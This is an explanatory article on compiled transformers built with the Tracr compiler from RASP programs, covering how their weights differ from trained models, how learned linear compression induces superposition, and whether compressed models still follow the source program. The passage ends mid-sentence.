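# Making compiled transformers resemble trained ones: compression, superposition and strict interchange intervention training

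## What is a compiled transformer, and how does it differ from a trained one?

A compiled transformer is a neural network whose weights come from a compiler, software that takes the source code of a short program and calculates the weights with which a transformer will run that program. Nearly all other transformers, including the ones behind chatbots, get their weights from training, in which an optimiser adjusts them in small steps until the outputs fit the data. Nobody picks the algorithm that a trained network ends up with, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find it afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes their field as the study of how a model computes its output, as opposed to which output it gives.

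Compiled transformers are useful for interpretability research because the algorithm they implement is known in advance. A researcher can run an interpretability method on a compiled model and compare the resulting explanation with the source code. Trained models usually have no source code to compare with. However, the weights a compiler writes look very little like the weights that training produces.

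### Transformers and the residual stream

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in small examples, single letters) and keeps a vector for each position in the sequence. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream, and work on compiled models has adopted this view. The stream starts as an embedding, a vector that encodes the token and its position. Each layer applies a linear map to the stream, computes something from the result and adds its output back to the stream. An attention layer turns the stream $h$ into $h + \mathrm{Attn}(h)$, and an MLP layer turns $h$ into $h + \mathrm{MLP}(h)$. Since layers only add to the stream, whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

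The two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer contains one or more heads, the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 to the positions it can access, and adds a weighted average of what it reads there to the stream. The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines the weights, while $W_{OV}$ determines what the head reads and which direction of the stream it writes to. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The units between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons.

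All layers read from and write to the stream through linear maps. One could therefore rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. This means that the individual coordinates of the stream generally have no special meaning.

### From a RASP program to weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language whose operations are designed to match the parts of a transformer. Every variable is a sequence as long as the input. The two built-in variables are `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Programs build all other variables with two kinds of operation.

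Elementwise operations change each entry independently of the others and correspond to MLPs. For example, `3*indices` turns 0, 1, 2 into 0, 3, 6. Select-aggregate operations combine entries from different positions and correspond to attention heads. `select` applies a yes-or-no test to every pair of positions and records the results in a square matrix. For each position, `aggregate` then averages a variable over the selected positions. If the first position selects only itself, the second selects the first two and the third selects all three, aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 gives 10, 15, 20. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

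Weiss and colleagues could tell from a RASP program how many layers and heads a transformer needs to run it, but they did not compute the transformer's weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that does. The compiler, also called Tracr, turns RASP programs into decoder-only transformers, the type used for language models, in six steps. First, it traces the program into a graph with one node per operation. Second, it infers the set of values each node can take, which is finite because the vocabulary and input length are finite. Third, it translates each node separately into an MLP or an attention head from a library of hand-engineered blocks. Fourth, it assigns the blocks to layers, using a heuristic that always respects the order of the computation but sometimes uses more layers than necessary. Fifth, it joins the blocks into one model and gives each variable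 its own residual-stream dimensions. Sixth, it converts this model from Craft, an intermediate language in which each dimension is labelled, into ordinary weight matrices.

The programmer must encode each variable as either categorical or numerical. A categorical variable with five possible values takes up five dimensions, with a 1 in the dimension of the current value and 0 in the others (a one-hot vector). A numerical variable takes up a single dimension, which holds its value. Tracr also restricts the language slightly. Programs may not join two selectors with "and" or "or", since an attention head has no natural counterpart to that, and every input must begin with a beginning-of-sequence token, "bos". With some rewriting, Lindner and colleagues still compiled a program for every task that Weiss and colleagues had described.

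### The program frac_prevs, layer by layer

The main example in the Tracr paper is `frac_prevs`, which computes at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Weiss and colleagues had already used the function as a part of a bracket-checking program, where the fraction of opening brackets minus the fraction of closing brackets shows whether the two balance. It has three lines:

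```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second lets every position select itself and all positions before it. The third averages the marks over the selected positions, which gives the fraction of them that hold an "x".

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, which consist of one-hot codes for token and position and a few special dimensions, such as one that always contains 1, which MLPs use as a constant. The other two hold the program's variables, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and are empty at the start.

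When the input is "bos x a c x", the dimensions for the token "a" and for position 1 both contain 1 at the "a" (positions are counted from 0, starting with the first token after bos). The first layer is an attention layer because the architecture always begins with one, but the program doesn't need attention yet, so the layer adds nothing. The next layer, an MLP, looks up the token and adds 1 to the `is_x` dimension wherever the token is "x". An attention head then carries out the second and third lines together. At the "c", for instance, it puts a weight of one third on each of "x", "a" and "c", whose `is_x` values are 1, 0 and 0, and adds their average, 1/3, to the `frac_prevs` dimension. The fourth and last layer is an MLP that also adds nothing. The output step then reads the `frac_prevs` dimension.

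| | bos | x | a | c | x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `is_x` after the first MLP | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` after the second attention layer | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made up of a set of features (properties or variables that the network represents) and the weighted connections between them. Researchers who study transformers often treat whole heads and MLPs as the nodes, so that a circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out a given computation. In `frac_prevs`, the circuit consists of the first MLP, the head in the second attention layer, and the connections from the embedding to both, from the MLP to the head, and from the head to the output. The other two layers, the first attention layer and the second MLP, play no part in the computation. Tracr's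 compiler gives users this list of components and connections, whereas researchers have to infer it from experiments when they study a trained model.

### What training does differently

Tracr reserves dimensions for each variable in every layer, even in layers that don't use it. For example, the `frac_prevs` dimension is zero until the third layer. The encoding that distinguishes "a" from "c" stays in the residual stream to the end, although the program never needs that distinction. All 14 directions are orthogonal, so no variable can interfere with another.

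Large trained models have no room for this. In their account of the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They also saw hints that some neurons and heads clear dimensions that earlier layers had filled. Another way to save space is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that partly overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in very small networks that had to squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and recover them. When the features were dense, meaning active most of the time, the networks gave the most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks began to store extra ones, at first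 in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why superposition works when features are sparse. Two independent features each equal 1 with a small probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network stores the first minus the second in a single dimension. A decoder that reads a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second is wrong only when both are active and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$. For $p$ = 5%, that is one input in 400, and the decoder accounts for about 95% of the variance of each feature. A linear decoder accounts for at most 50%, however rare the features are. So superposition depends both on sparse features and on a nonlinear step that filters out the interference. The compiled `frac_prevs` contains no superposition, and Lindner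 and colleagues had to train a compressed version of it, with fewer than 14 dimensions, to produce some.

The compiler also lines up its variables with the coordinate axes, so you can read the program's variables directly from the numbers in a Tracr model's residual stream, as in the table above. Nothing in training pushes features in the residual stream to line up this way. The axes matter more inside an MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but even there many neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make circuits hard to follow. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections.

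Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, though superposition is the usual explanation for them. Shi and colleagues take two features that lie along two neuron axes and rotate both by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features are still at right angles and no information is lost. Lindner and colleagues mention the same trick as an easy way to make a compiled model less transparent. It would hide `is_x` from casual inspection by removing the variables' alignment with the axes, but each variable would still have its own direction, so the model would still lack superposition.

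The weights of compiled transformers also differ from those of trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in Tracr's models are zero, and that the task uses only a small portion of the activations. They also measured how far the weights of a compiled `frac_prevs` model are from those of a natural model, a transformer trained on the task alone. The nonzero weights follow a few hand-made templates. An MLP that maps one categorical variable to another is a lookup table. With two categorical inputs, its first layer encodes every possible pair of values and its second looks up the result. For numerical variables, the MLP sorts the input into narrow buckets and assigns an output to each bucket.

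Attention in a compiled model is close to all-or-nothing. A head gives a score of 1 to each token that the program selects, 0 to the others and, in the usual setting, 1/2 to bos. Tracr then multiplies the scores by 100 before the softmax, the function that turns scores into weights by exponentiating them. A selected token gets more than $10^{21}$ times the weight of bos, so the selected tokens share the attention equally and everything else gets practically none. If the program selects no token, bos takes practically all the weight and serves as a neutral default. Trained heads can weight positions by degrees. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates ordinarily trained transformers back into code, uses a new dialect of RASP that includes the softmax, because the older dialects were not suited to representing trained attention faithfully.

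Finally, Tracr leaves out layer normalisation, which nearly all language models use to rescale the residual stream before each layer. It can't simply be added back, because the compiled `frac_prevs` stores the fraction 1/3 as the number 1/3 in one dimension, and a rescaling that depends on all the other dimensions would change that number. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, encountered this problem when writing exact arithmetic circuits directly into pretrained language models, where the rescaling factor varies more than 250-fold. According to Sah, Tracr also assumes that models have MLP bias terms and absolute position encodings, which many current language models lack.

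These differences are more worrying because training only sometimes arrives at the same algorithm as the RASP program. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, using the number of layers and heads that their RASP programs called for, and the best run on each task reached at least 96% accuracy. When the task was to count how often each token occurs (with a bos token in the input), the trained head attended to the same positions as the program. When the task was to reverse the input, the second layer matched the program but the first did not. The program spreads its attention evenly in that layer to compute the length, while the trained head attended more to the last position. For sorting, the program needs two layers, but a transformer with one layer did as well as one with two. It had apparently learned to count the occurrences of each letter and work out the sorted sequence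 from the counts, which is possible because the alphabet is small. RASP is also narrower than what language models do, since it maps inputs to definite outputs, whereas circuits in language models often just raise or lower the probability of certain next tokens.

### Why the difference matters

A method's score on a compiled model can reflect the model's tidiness more than the method's quality. For example, a method that looks for a network's variables by examining one coordinate of the residual stream at a time would find `is_x` in the compiled `frac_prevs` and get a perfect score. It could fail completely on a natural model for the same task, where the corresponding information may lie along a direction that isn't aligned with any one coordinate. A method that finds circuits by discarding connections with small weights would have a similar advantage on a compiled model, because most of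 the irrelevant weights are exactly zero.

Lindner and colleagues advise researchers to make sure that a tool does not exploit the neat layout of compiled models, and to treat success on them as "a minimum bar" and not as full validation. They add that some methods might rely on properties that only trained models have, so failure on compiled models may not rule a method out. For example, `frac_prevs` has no overlapping features, so a poor result there for a method that separates such features would be little evidence about its value elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues go further and call the lack of realism a concrete threat to the validity of any evaluation that uses Tracr's models. They are also concerned about method development, because methods for evaluating circuits have built-in biases toward some explanations over others, and researchers cannot sensibly tune those biases on networks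 this unusual.

Researchers still use compiled models because it is hard to be certain about a mechanism any other way. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two RASP programs that detect an "a" followed directly by a "b". One applies a single joint rule, and the other combines separate checks of the previous and the current letter. The two compiled models agree at all 98 positions across all 30 sequences of one to four letters. Their outputs on these inputs therefore can't distinguish them, but the source code shows that their mechanisms differ.

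Language models can now write such networks too. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier models receive the description and source code of a game, decide what each hidden unit of a small network should compute, and write down the weights. This could supply test cases for more varied and realistic tasks than RASP programs cover. However, the weights are no more natural than a compiler's. Some are as high as 1,000, which makes the units behave like on/off switches, and it is still unclear how relevant these networks are to normally trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the compiler but alters its output, translating Tracr-compiled RASP programs into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained ones.

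## How does Tracr compress a compiled model into fewer dimensions?

Lindner and colleagues compress a compiled model by shrinking its residual stream while leaving its layers unchanged. They use gradient descent to learn a single matrix that maps between the compiled model's labelled dimensions and a smaller number of unlabelled ones. They hoped this would make Tracr's models more efficient and realistic. It would also let them study superposition in a transformer that carries out several steps. Earlier work had covered only very simple algorithms in networks of one or two layers.

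The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, where Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of a trained network as a noisy, compressed version of a larger network in which every feature has its own dimension. That larger network is hypothetical for a trained model, but Tracr's compiler produces a real one before compression, so researchers can see what happens to each feature.

### One matrix for every read and write

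Suppose the compiled model has $D$ dimensions and the compressed one has $d$. The learned matrix $W$ then has $D$ rows and $d$ columns. With activations written as row vectors, the compressed model runs as follows:

1. The embedding produces its usual $D$ numbers for each token. Multiplying them by $W$ gives $d$ numbers, which form the initial residual stream.
2. Before a layer reads the stream, the model multiplies it by the transpose $W^T$. This gives $D$ numbers in the format that the layer expects.
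3. The layer runs with its compiled weights and outputs $D$ numbers.
4. The model multiplies this output by $W$ and adds the resulting $d$ numbers to the stream.
5. After the last layer, $W^T$ expands the stream once more, and the output step reads the answer from its usual dimension.

Every layer uses the same $W$, and all other weights stay frozen. For `frac_prevs` with $D$ = 14 and $d$ = 8, training adjusts only the 112 entries of $W$.

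Each row of $W$ is the direction that represents one of the original features in the smaller stream. Since the translation is linear, the compressed stream equals the sum of everything written so far, multiplied by $W$. A layer that reads it back gets that sum multiplied by $WW^T$. Compression therefore has the same effect as putting the $D$ by $D$ matrix $WW^T$ in front of every layer. This would change nothing if the matrix were the identity, but its rank is at most $d$, so it can't be the identity when $d$ is smaller than $D$, and some information must be lost or mixed up.

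The entry of $WW^T$ for features $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of their directions. On the diagonal, a 1 means the feature is recovered at full strength and a 0 means it is lost. Off the diagonal, the entry is how much one feature leaks into the other's reading. DeepMind shows this table for `frac_prevs` as a heatmap in Tracr's public repository, though it left out the code for learning $W$. Lindner and colleagues label their version of the plot $W^TW$, which for a $D$ by $d$ matrix would be a $d$ by $d$ table. The label fits the convention of Elhage and colleagues, who write activations as column vectors and give each feature a column of $W$. Under that convention, $W^TW$ is the same table as $WW^T$ here.

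After training, multiplying $W$ into the neighbouring weights gives an ordinary transformer with a $d$-dimensional residual stream. An MLP's first matrix $W_1$ becomes $W^TW_1$, and its second matrix $W_2$ becomes $W_2W$. Wherever $W$ mixes features, these products lose most of the zeros that make compiled weights recognisable. However, the MLP still has the same number of neurons, and they compute the same functions as before, so this method puts the stored features into superposition but not the computation.

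Lindner and colleagues considered looser designs, such as using a different matrix for each layer, using separate matrices for reading and writing, or training some of the other weights as well. These would give the model more freedom and perhaps make it more realistic, but they would also make it easier for training to move away from the known algorithm. *Projected Compression* (2025), a later method for making large transformers smaller, allows more of that freedom. It places one learned matrix on each side of a frozen weight matrix $W$, so that the compressed weights are $P_1WP_2$, and then adds trainable weights that start at zero. The added weights make sense when the aim is a smaller model, but they would be a problem for Tracr because nobody would know what they had learned to do.

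### The loss and the training run

Training minimises the average, over inputs $x$, of the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} = \sum_i \lVert o_i(x) - \hat{o}_i(x) \rVert^2$$

The output loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ compares the final outputs of the compiled and compressed models. It is the mean squared error for programs with numerical outputs, such as `frac_prevs`, and the cross-entropy for programs with categorical outputs. The layer loss compares $o_i$, the output of layer $i$ in the compiled model, with $\hat{o}_i$, the same layer's output in the compressed model. The comparison is entry by entry because the frozen layers still produce $D$ labelled numbers.

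The output loss trains the compressed model to solve the task, and the layer loss trains it to do so in the same way as the compiled model. With the output loss alone, the model could reach the answer 1/3 at the "c" in "bos x a c x" by any method. The layer loss also penalizes the first MLP unless it outputs a 1 for `is_x` at each "x" and a 0 elsewhere, and it penalizes any output from the two idle layers. Lindner and colleagues weighted the two losses equally and got similar results with other weightings. But the layer loss is only a penalty, and their compressed sorting model reached nearly perfect accuracy with layer outputs that clearly differed from the compiled model's.

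Neither loss compares the residual streams directly. Some features, such as `tokens:a`, the dimension that contains a 1 wherever the token is "a", come from the embedding rather than from any layer's output. Losing such a feature therefore increases the loss only if it changes some layer's output or the final answer.

Lindner and colleagues trained $W$ with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, for 300,000 steps with 256 inputs per step. The learning rate fell linearly from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ over the first half of training. A run took one to four hours on two CPU cores, depending on the size of the compiled model. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With their settings, including a weight decay of 0.1, this shrinkage would reduce a row of $W$ to less than a thousandth of its original size if nothing else acted on it, so features that don't help tend to disappear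 from the stream.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows when features can share space. Take three features, each either 0 or 1, and a stream with two dimensions. The most even arrangement places their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WW^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

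Each feature overlaps with itself by 1 and with each of the others by -1/2. If only the first feature is active, the features are (1, 0, 0), the stream contains (1, 0), and a layer reads back (1, -1/2, -1/2). The first number is right and the other two are interference. A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, removes the interference and returns exactly (1, 0, 0). The table shows the results when more features are active.

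| Active features | Stream | Read back | After a ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| first | (1, 0) | (1, -1/2, -1/2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| first and second | (1/2, √3/2) | (1/2, 1/2, -1) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| all three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With two active features, the right pair is still nonzero after the ReLU, but each feature reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Doubling the output would correct this, but a single active feature would then read as 2. With all three active, the directions cancel and the stream is the same as when none are active, so no later layer can recover the difference.

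Elhage and colleagues found that this triangle is the best arrangement for three features that are equally important and equally sparse. Their analysis shows that when only one feature is active, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss, because the ReLU removes them. Small positive overlaps are nearly as harmless, since a slightly negative bias can push them below zero before the ReLU is applied. Overlaps increase the loss when several features are active together, which seldom happens if the features are sparse.

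For features that never occur together, it doesn't happen, and only the first two rows of the table apply. Compiled models have many such features because Tracr encodes categorical variables as one-hot vectors. For example, a token can't be at positions 1 and 2 at once, so `indices:1` and `indices:2` are never both active. Elhage and colleagues saw the same tendency in networks they trained on features of which at most one could be active at a time. When these networks had too few dimensions, they placed such features in opposite directions.

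Similarly, interference between two features in a language model can be harmless because they are never active together. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, discusses interference weights, which are connections between features that run through the low-dimensional residual stream and are either useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the connections between features made no difference across millions of tokens because the connected features were never active at the same time.

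### What happens to frac_prevs

The compiled `frac_prevs` model has 14 dimensions and can be compressed to about 6 while still solving the task essentially as well. With fewer than 6, its answers become less accurate. Lindner and colleagues looked most closely at the model with 8 dimensions, which is slightly more than it needs.

The features that matter most to the program, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly get their own dimensions. Compression drops `tokens:a`, `tokens:b` and `tokens:c`, which the program never needs to tell apart. Keeping them would take up space and interfere with features that the layers use. The position features remain, but in overlapping directions. One small transformer running a known program therefore shows all three outcomes that Elhage and colleagues had found for features in toy models (a dedicated dimension, a shared one or none).

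The overlap between positions looks like the triangle example, but Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU directly after the step that reads the features back, and Tracr's compression doesn't. Any interference therefore has to be removed inside the frozen layers. To compute `frac_prevs`, the attention head needs equal scores for all the positions it selects. Suppose the inputs had only three positions, represented by directions at 120 degrees to each other. At the second position, the head should give the three positions scores of 1, 1 and 0. Because it reads both its own position and the others' through $WW^T$, the scores would be 0, 3/4 and -3/4. After Tracr's multiplication by 100 and the softmax, nearly all the attention would go to the second position itself. For the input "bos x a", the model would then give a fraction of 0 at the "a" instead of 1/2. So although positions never occur together,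 training has to find directions for them that keep the scores of the selected positions nearly equal, which a regular triangle doesn't do.

`tokens:x` and `is_x` also overlap, but for a different reason. The first comes from the embedding and the second from the first MLP, but after that MLP has run, both are 1 at every "x" and 0 everywhere else. If their directions have a positive overlap $g$, the attention head's reading of `is_x` at an "x" is the squared length of the `is_x` direction plus $g$. The reading is therefore correct when the squared length is $1 - g$, for example 3/4 when the overlap is 1/4. At all other letters both features are 0, so the overlap adds nothing to the reading. Two features that always have the same value can therefore overlap without causing an error in what the head reads, and no ReLU is needed.

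This fits what Elhage and colleagues observed for correlated features. Their networks tended to keep such features at right angles, placed them side by side when there were too few dimensions, and merged them into one when there were fewer still. In their experiments the correlation came from the synthetic data, whereas the `frac_prevs` model computes one feature from the other partway through the network. Lindner and colleagues regard this as a step beyond earlier work on superposition, since variables in a multi-step algorithm often depend on each other like this. They suggest trying to predict from a program's source code which of its features will overlap. Researchers could also test a method for undoing superposition by checking whether it recovers a compressed model's original features, which the compiler has already labelled.

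### Why PCA keeps the wrong features

Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to reduce the number of dimensions in a dataset, finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most and discards the rest. Lindner and colleagues applied it to the same model and kept the first 8 components. The resulting table of overlaps looks quite different from the learned matrix's table. The learned matrix retains the features needed for the task and discards ones like `tokens:a`.

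The difference arises because PCA measures only how much the activations vary, and a feature can vary a lot without affecting the answer. Suppose that the letters a, b, c and x are equally common. Each token feature is then 1 a quarter of the time, so `tokens:a`, which the program ignores, and `tokens:x`, which it needs, both have a variance of 3/16. The value of `frac_prevs` is an average over the letters so far, and averages vary less. Its variance at the $k$-th letter is 3/16 divided by $k$, so by the fourth letter it is a quarter of the variance of `tokens:a`. PCA therefore gives more weight to the irrelevant `tokens:a` than to `frac_prevs`, the program's answer.

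PCA would be the right tool if the aim were to reconstruct the whole residual stream with the least squared error. Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear network trained to reconstruct its input essentially performs PCA. Tracr's $W$ is also a linear map, but it compresses better than PCA here because its loss is measured after the frozen layers have used the information, so an error in `frac_prevs` raises the loss a lot and an error in `tokens:a` doesn't raise it at all.

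The same weakness affects methods that compress large transformers. *Learning Functional Subspaces for Neural Network Compression* (2026) criticises approaches that keep the directions with the most energy in each layer, because they drop low-energy directions even when the network's output depends on them. Compressing each layer separately also fails to account for how the remaining errors grow or cancel in later layers. Tracr's output loss accounts for this because it compares the two models after all the layers have run.

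### How much of the saving is superposition?

The drop from 14 dimensions to 6 overstates how densely `frac_prevs` is packed. Three of the 14 features disappear because the program doesn't need them, and others are partly redundant. Exactly one token feature is active at each position, so the constant feature `one` always equals the sum of the token features. Similarly, `is_x` repeats the information in `tokens:x`. Removing unused and duplicate information saves space without superposition, so the overlapping position features are better evidence of superposition than the number of dimensions saved.

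Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure superposition directly. They compressed Tracr models for two other tasks, reversing and sorting a sequence, and added the ReLU that the original method lacks, which should have made superposition easier. To count features, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features of which only a few are active at a time. They then calculated the number of "effective features" from how evenly the total activation was spread over these features. This number is the fewest neurons that could carry the same features without interference. More effective features than dimensions would mean superposition.

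Bereska and colleagues found no superposition when they compressed Tracr models for reversal and sorting. The compiled reversal model had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, and the sorting model had about 10. Transformers trained from scratch on the two tasks had the same numbers of effective features. As the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the ratio of effective features to dimensions rose from about 0.3 to 1 and then stopped rising. When they reduced the dimensions further, the number of effective features fell with it, and eventually the models failed at the task. They think this is because features in sequence tasks are active too consistently for interference to stay small, though they describe the analysis as preliminary.

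This doesn't contradict the overlaps in `frac_prevs`, since the programs and the measurements both differ. Reversing a sequence requires the identity of every token, whereas `frac_prevs` doesn't need to distinguish most tokens from one another. Directions can also overlap without there being more effective features than dimensions. But the result does suggest that linear compression of a small compiled program mainly removes dimensions the program doesn't need, and is unlikely to pack features as densely as a language model does. Using the same measure on the small language model Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues found about 20 times as many features as neurons in an early MLP layer.

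## Does the compressed model still run the original program?

A compressed model can give the right answers and still compute them differently from the compiled model. The source code then no longer describes what the model is doing. Lindner and colleagues checked for this by comparing each layer's output in the two models using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Some compressed models reached almost 100% accuracy with a similarity well below 1, and the researchers looked closely at one of these, the compressed model of a sorting program called `sort_unique`.

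### The sorting experiment

`sort_unique` sorts a sequence of numbers that has no duplicates:

```
target_pos = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, <))
result = aggregate(select(target_pos, indices, ==), tokens)
```

For each token, the first line selects all the smaller tokens and counts them. The count is the token's place in the sorted sequence: a token with two smaller ones belongs at position 2, counting from 0. In the second line, each position selects the token that belongs there and copies it. (Lindner and colleagues spread the program over four lines. They also print `<=` as the first comparison, but they describe a count of smaller tokens, which requires `<`.)

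Tracr turns `selector_width` into an attention head followed by an MLP. If a token has $w$ smaller tokens, the head spreads its attention equally over those tokens and bos. It reads a 1 at bos and a 0 everywhere else, so it outputs $1/(1+w)$. The MLP converts this fraction back into $w$ and writes it as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the dimension `target_pos:2` if $w$ is 2. A second attention layer then moves the tokens, and the last MLP does nothing. For the input "bos 3 1 2", the steps are:

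| | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output of the first head | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| `target_pos` | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sorted output at this position | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The compressed model sorts almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the compiled model stays around 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to `target_pos`, which the compiled model encodes with one dimension per possible position. The compressed model seems to store the position as a number in a single dimension. The layers can produce different outputs even though their weights are frozen, because compression changes what they read from the residual stream.

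The evidence for the numerical code is indirect. Lindner and colleagues inferred it from the layers' average outputs, and they don't report changing the number to see whether the token moves. A single number also can't be the full explanation. For any given position, an attention head's score is a linear function of the stream at the token being scored. If the stream represented the target position only as a number, the score would rise or fall steadily with that number, so the head could pick out the first or last token in the sorted order but never one in the middle. Tracr's own attention heads avoid this problem because they match only on categorical variables.

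The compressed model must therefore also use other information. One candidate is the fraction $1/(1+w)$, which the first head leaves in the stream. A head that scores tokens by $-w - 4/(1+w)$ gives -4, -3 and about -3.3 to tokens with zero, one and two smaller tokens, so it picks the middle one. It isn't known whether the compressed model does anything like this.

### Can researchers still trust the compiler's labels?

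Suppose a researcher tests an interpretability tool on the compressed sorting model and scores it against the compiler's labels, which list a separate dimension for each position. If the tool correctly reports that one direction holds the target position as a number, the researcher will count this as a mistake. A tool that reports the one-hot code will get full marks, even though the compressed model no longer uses that code. Lindner and colleagues call the result a setback for adding compression to the compiler, because its annotations are no longer an exact ground truth.

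How serious this is depends on how detailed the ground truth needs to be. The two lines of `sort_unique` don't specify how to store `target_pos`. Tracr sets that with an annotation it adds to each variable, which defaults to one-hot. The compressed model may still count the smaller tokens and then move each token to its place, and if so, the program would still describe it correctly. But the experiment doesn't establish this, because it compared layer outputs and didn't test which steps the final answer depends on.

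A cosine similarity of 1 wouldn't prove that the algorithm had survived. In `frac_prevs`, the features `tokens:x` and `is_x` have overlapping directions after compression. If the overlap is 1/4, a quarter of what the attention head reads as `is_x` comes straight from the embedding, and only three quarters comes from the MLP that is supposed to compute it. Every layer can still produce exactly the right output, even though part of the information takes a route that isn't in the program.

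Bereska and colleagues later compressed a sorting model too, and gave the layer loss 100 times the weight of the output loss. This might have preserved the one-hot code, but their analysis doesn't show whether it did. They selected models with perfect accuracy and counted the features in the last layer, whereas Lindner and colleagues found the change in an intermediate variable.

Lindner and colleagues also see the mismatch as an opportunity, because studying such cases could reveal how networks naturally represent a computation without the work of reverse-engineering an entire model. Here, gradient descent found an encoding that the programmer hadn't chosen, and the compiler's labels showed where to look for it. The approach is limited because almost everything in a compressed model still comes from the compiler. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*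 studies the same question in ordinarily trained transformers. It finds that small models that generalise to longer inputs can contain simple RASP-like programs, at least on formal tasks. The number of paths through the residual stream grows exponentially with depth, which makes a direct translation of such a model far too long to read. The method therefore has to simplify the program afterwards.

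### What compression can't change

Compression can change how a model stores its variables, but it leaves much of the compiled structure in place. Let $s$ be the compressed stream, written as a row vector, and $\sigma$ the MLP's nonlinear function. A compiled MLP with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ then adds the following to the stream:

$$\sigma(s\,W^TW_1)\,W_2W$$

If $W_1$ or $W_2$ is zero, so is its product with $W$, whatever values training gives to $W$. The same is true of an attention head, whose matrix $W_{OV}$ becomes $W^TW_{OV}W$. The two idle layers of `frac_prevs` therefore stay idle after compression. Gupta and colleagues' main criticism of the method is that it doesn't change the model's structure, and components that are entirely zero stay in the final model. A tool can identify these unneeded components by checking for zero weights, which wouldn't usually work on a natural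 model because its unneeded components usually have nonzero weights.

The MLP's neurons also keep their original functions. A neuron that the compiler built to respond to one value in a lookup table still responds to that value, apart from any interference in the stream. Compression therefore doesn't create the polysemantic neurons that make trained models hard to interpret. A researcher could largely ignore the compressed stream and read the program from the neurons.

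*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of superposition. In representational superposition, the model stores features it has already computed by packing them together. In computational superposition, it computes with more features than it has neurons. Linear compression can produce only representational superposition, and only in the residual stream. The paper predicts that trained models also pack features into the queries, keys and values inside attention heads, but compression does not change the number of dimensions inside each head.

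### Dense weights without superposition

A compressed model has far fewer zeros in its weights than a compiled one, which makes it look more like a trained model. But dense weights aren't evidence of superposition. To see why, let $W$ be a rotation with as many columns as rows, so that $d = D$ and $WW^T$ is the identity matrix. If the original stream is $h$, the rotated stream is $hW$, and a layer reads back

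$$(hW)W^T = h.$$

Every layer gets exactly the input it had before, so the model behaves identically. Take just the two variables of `frac_prevs` and the rotation

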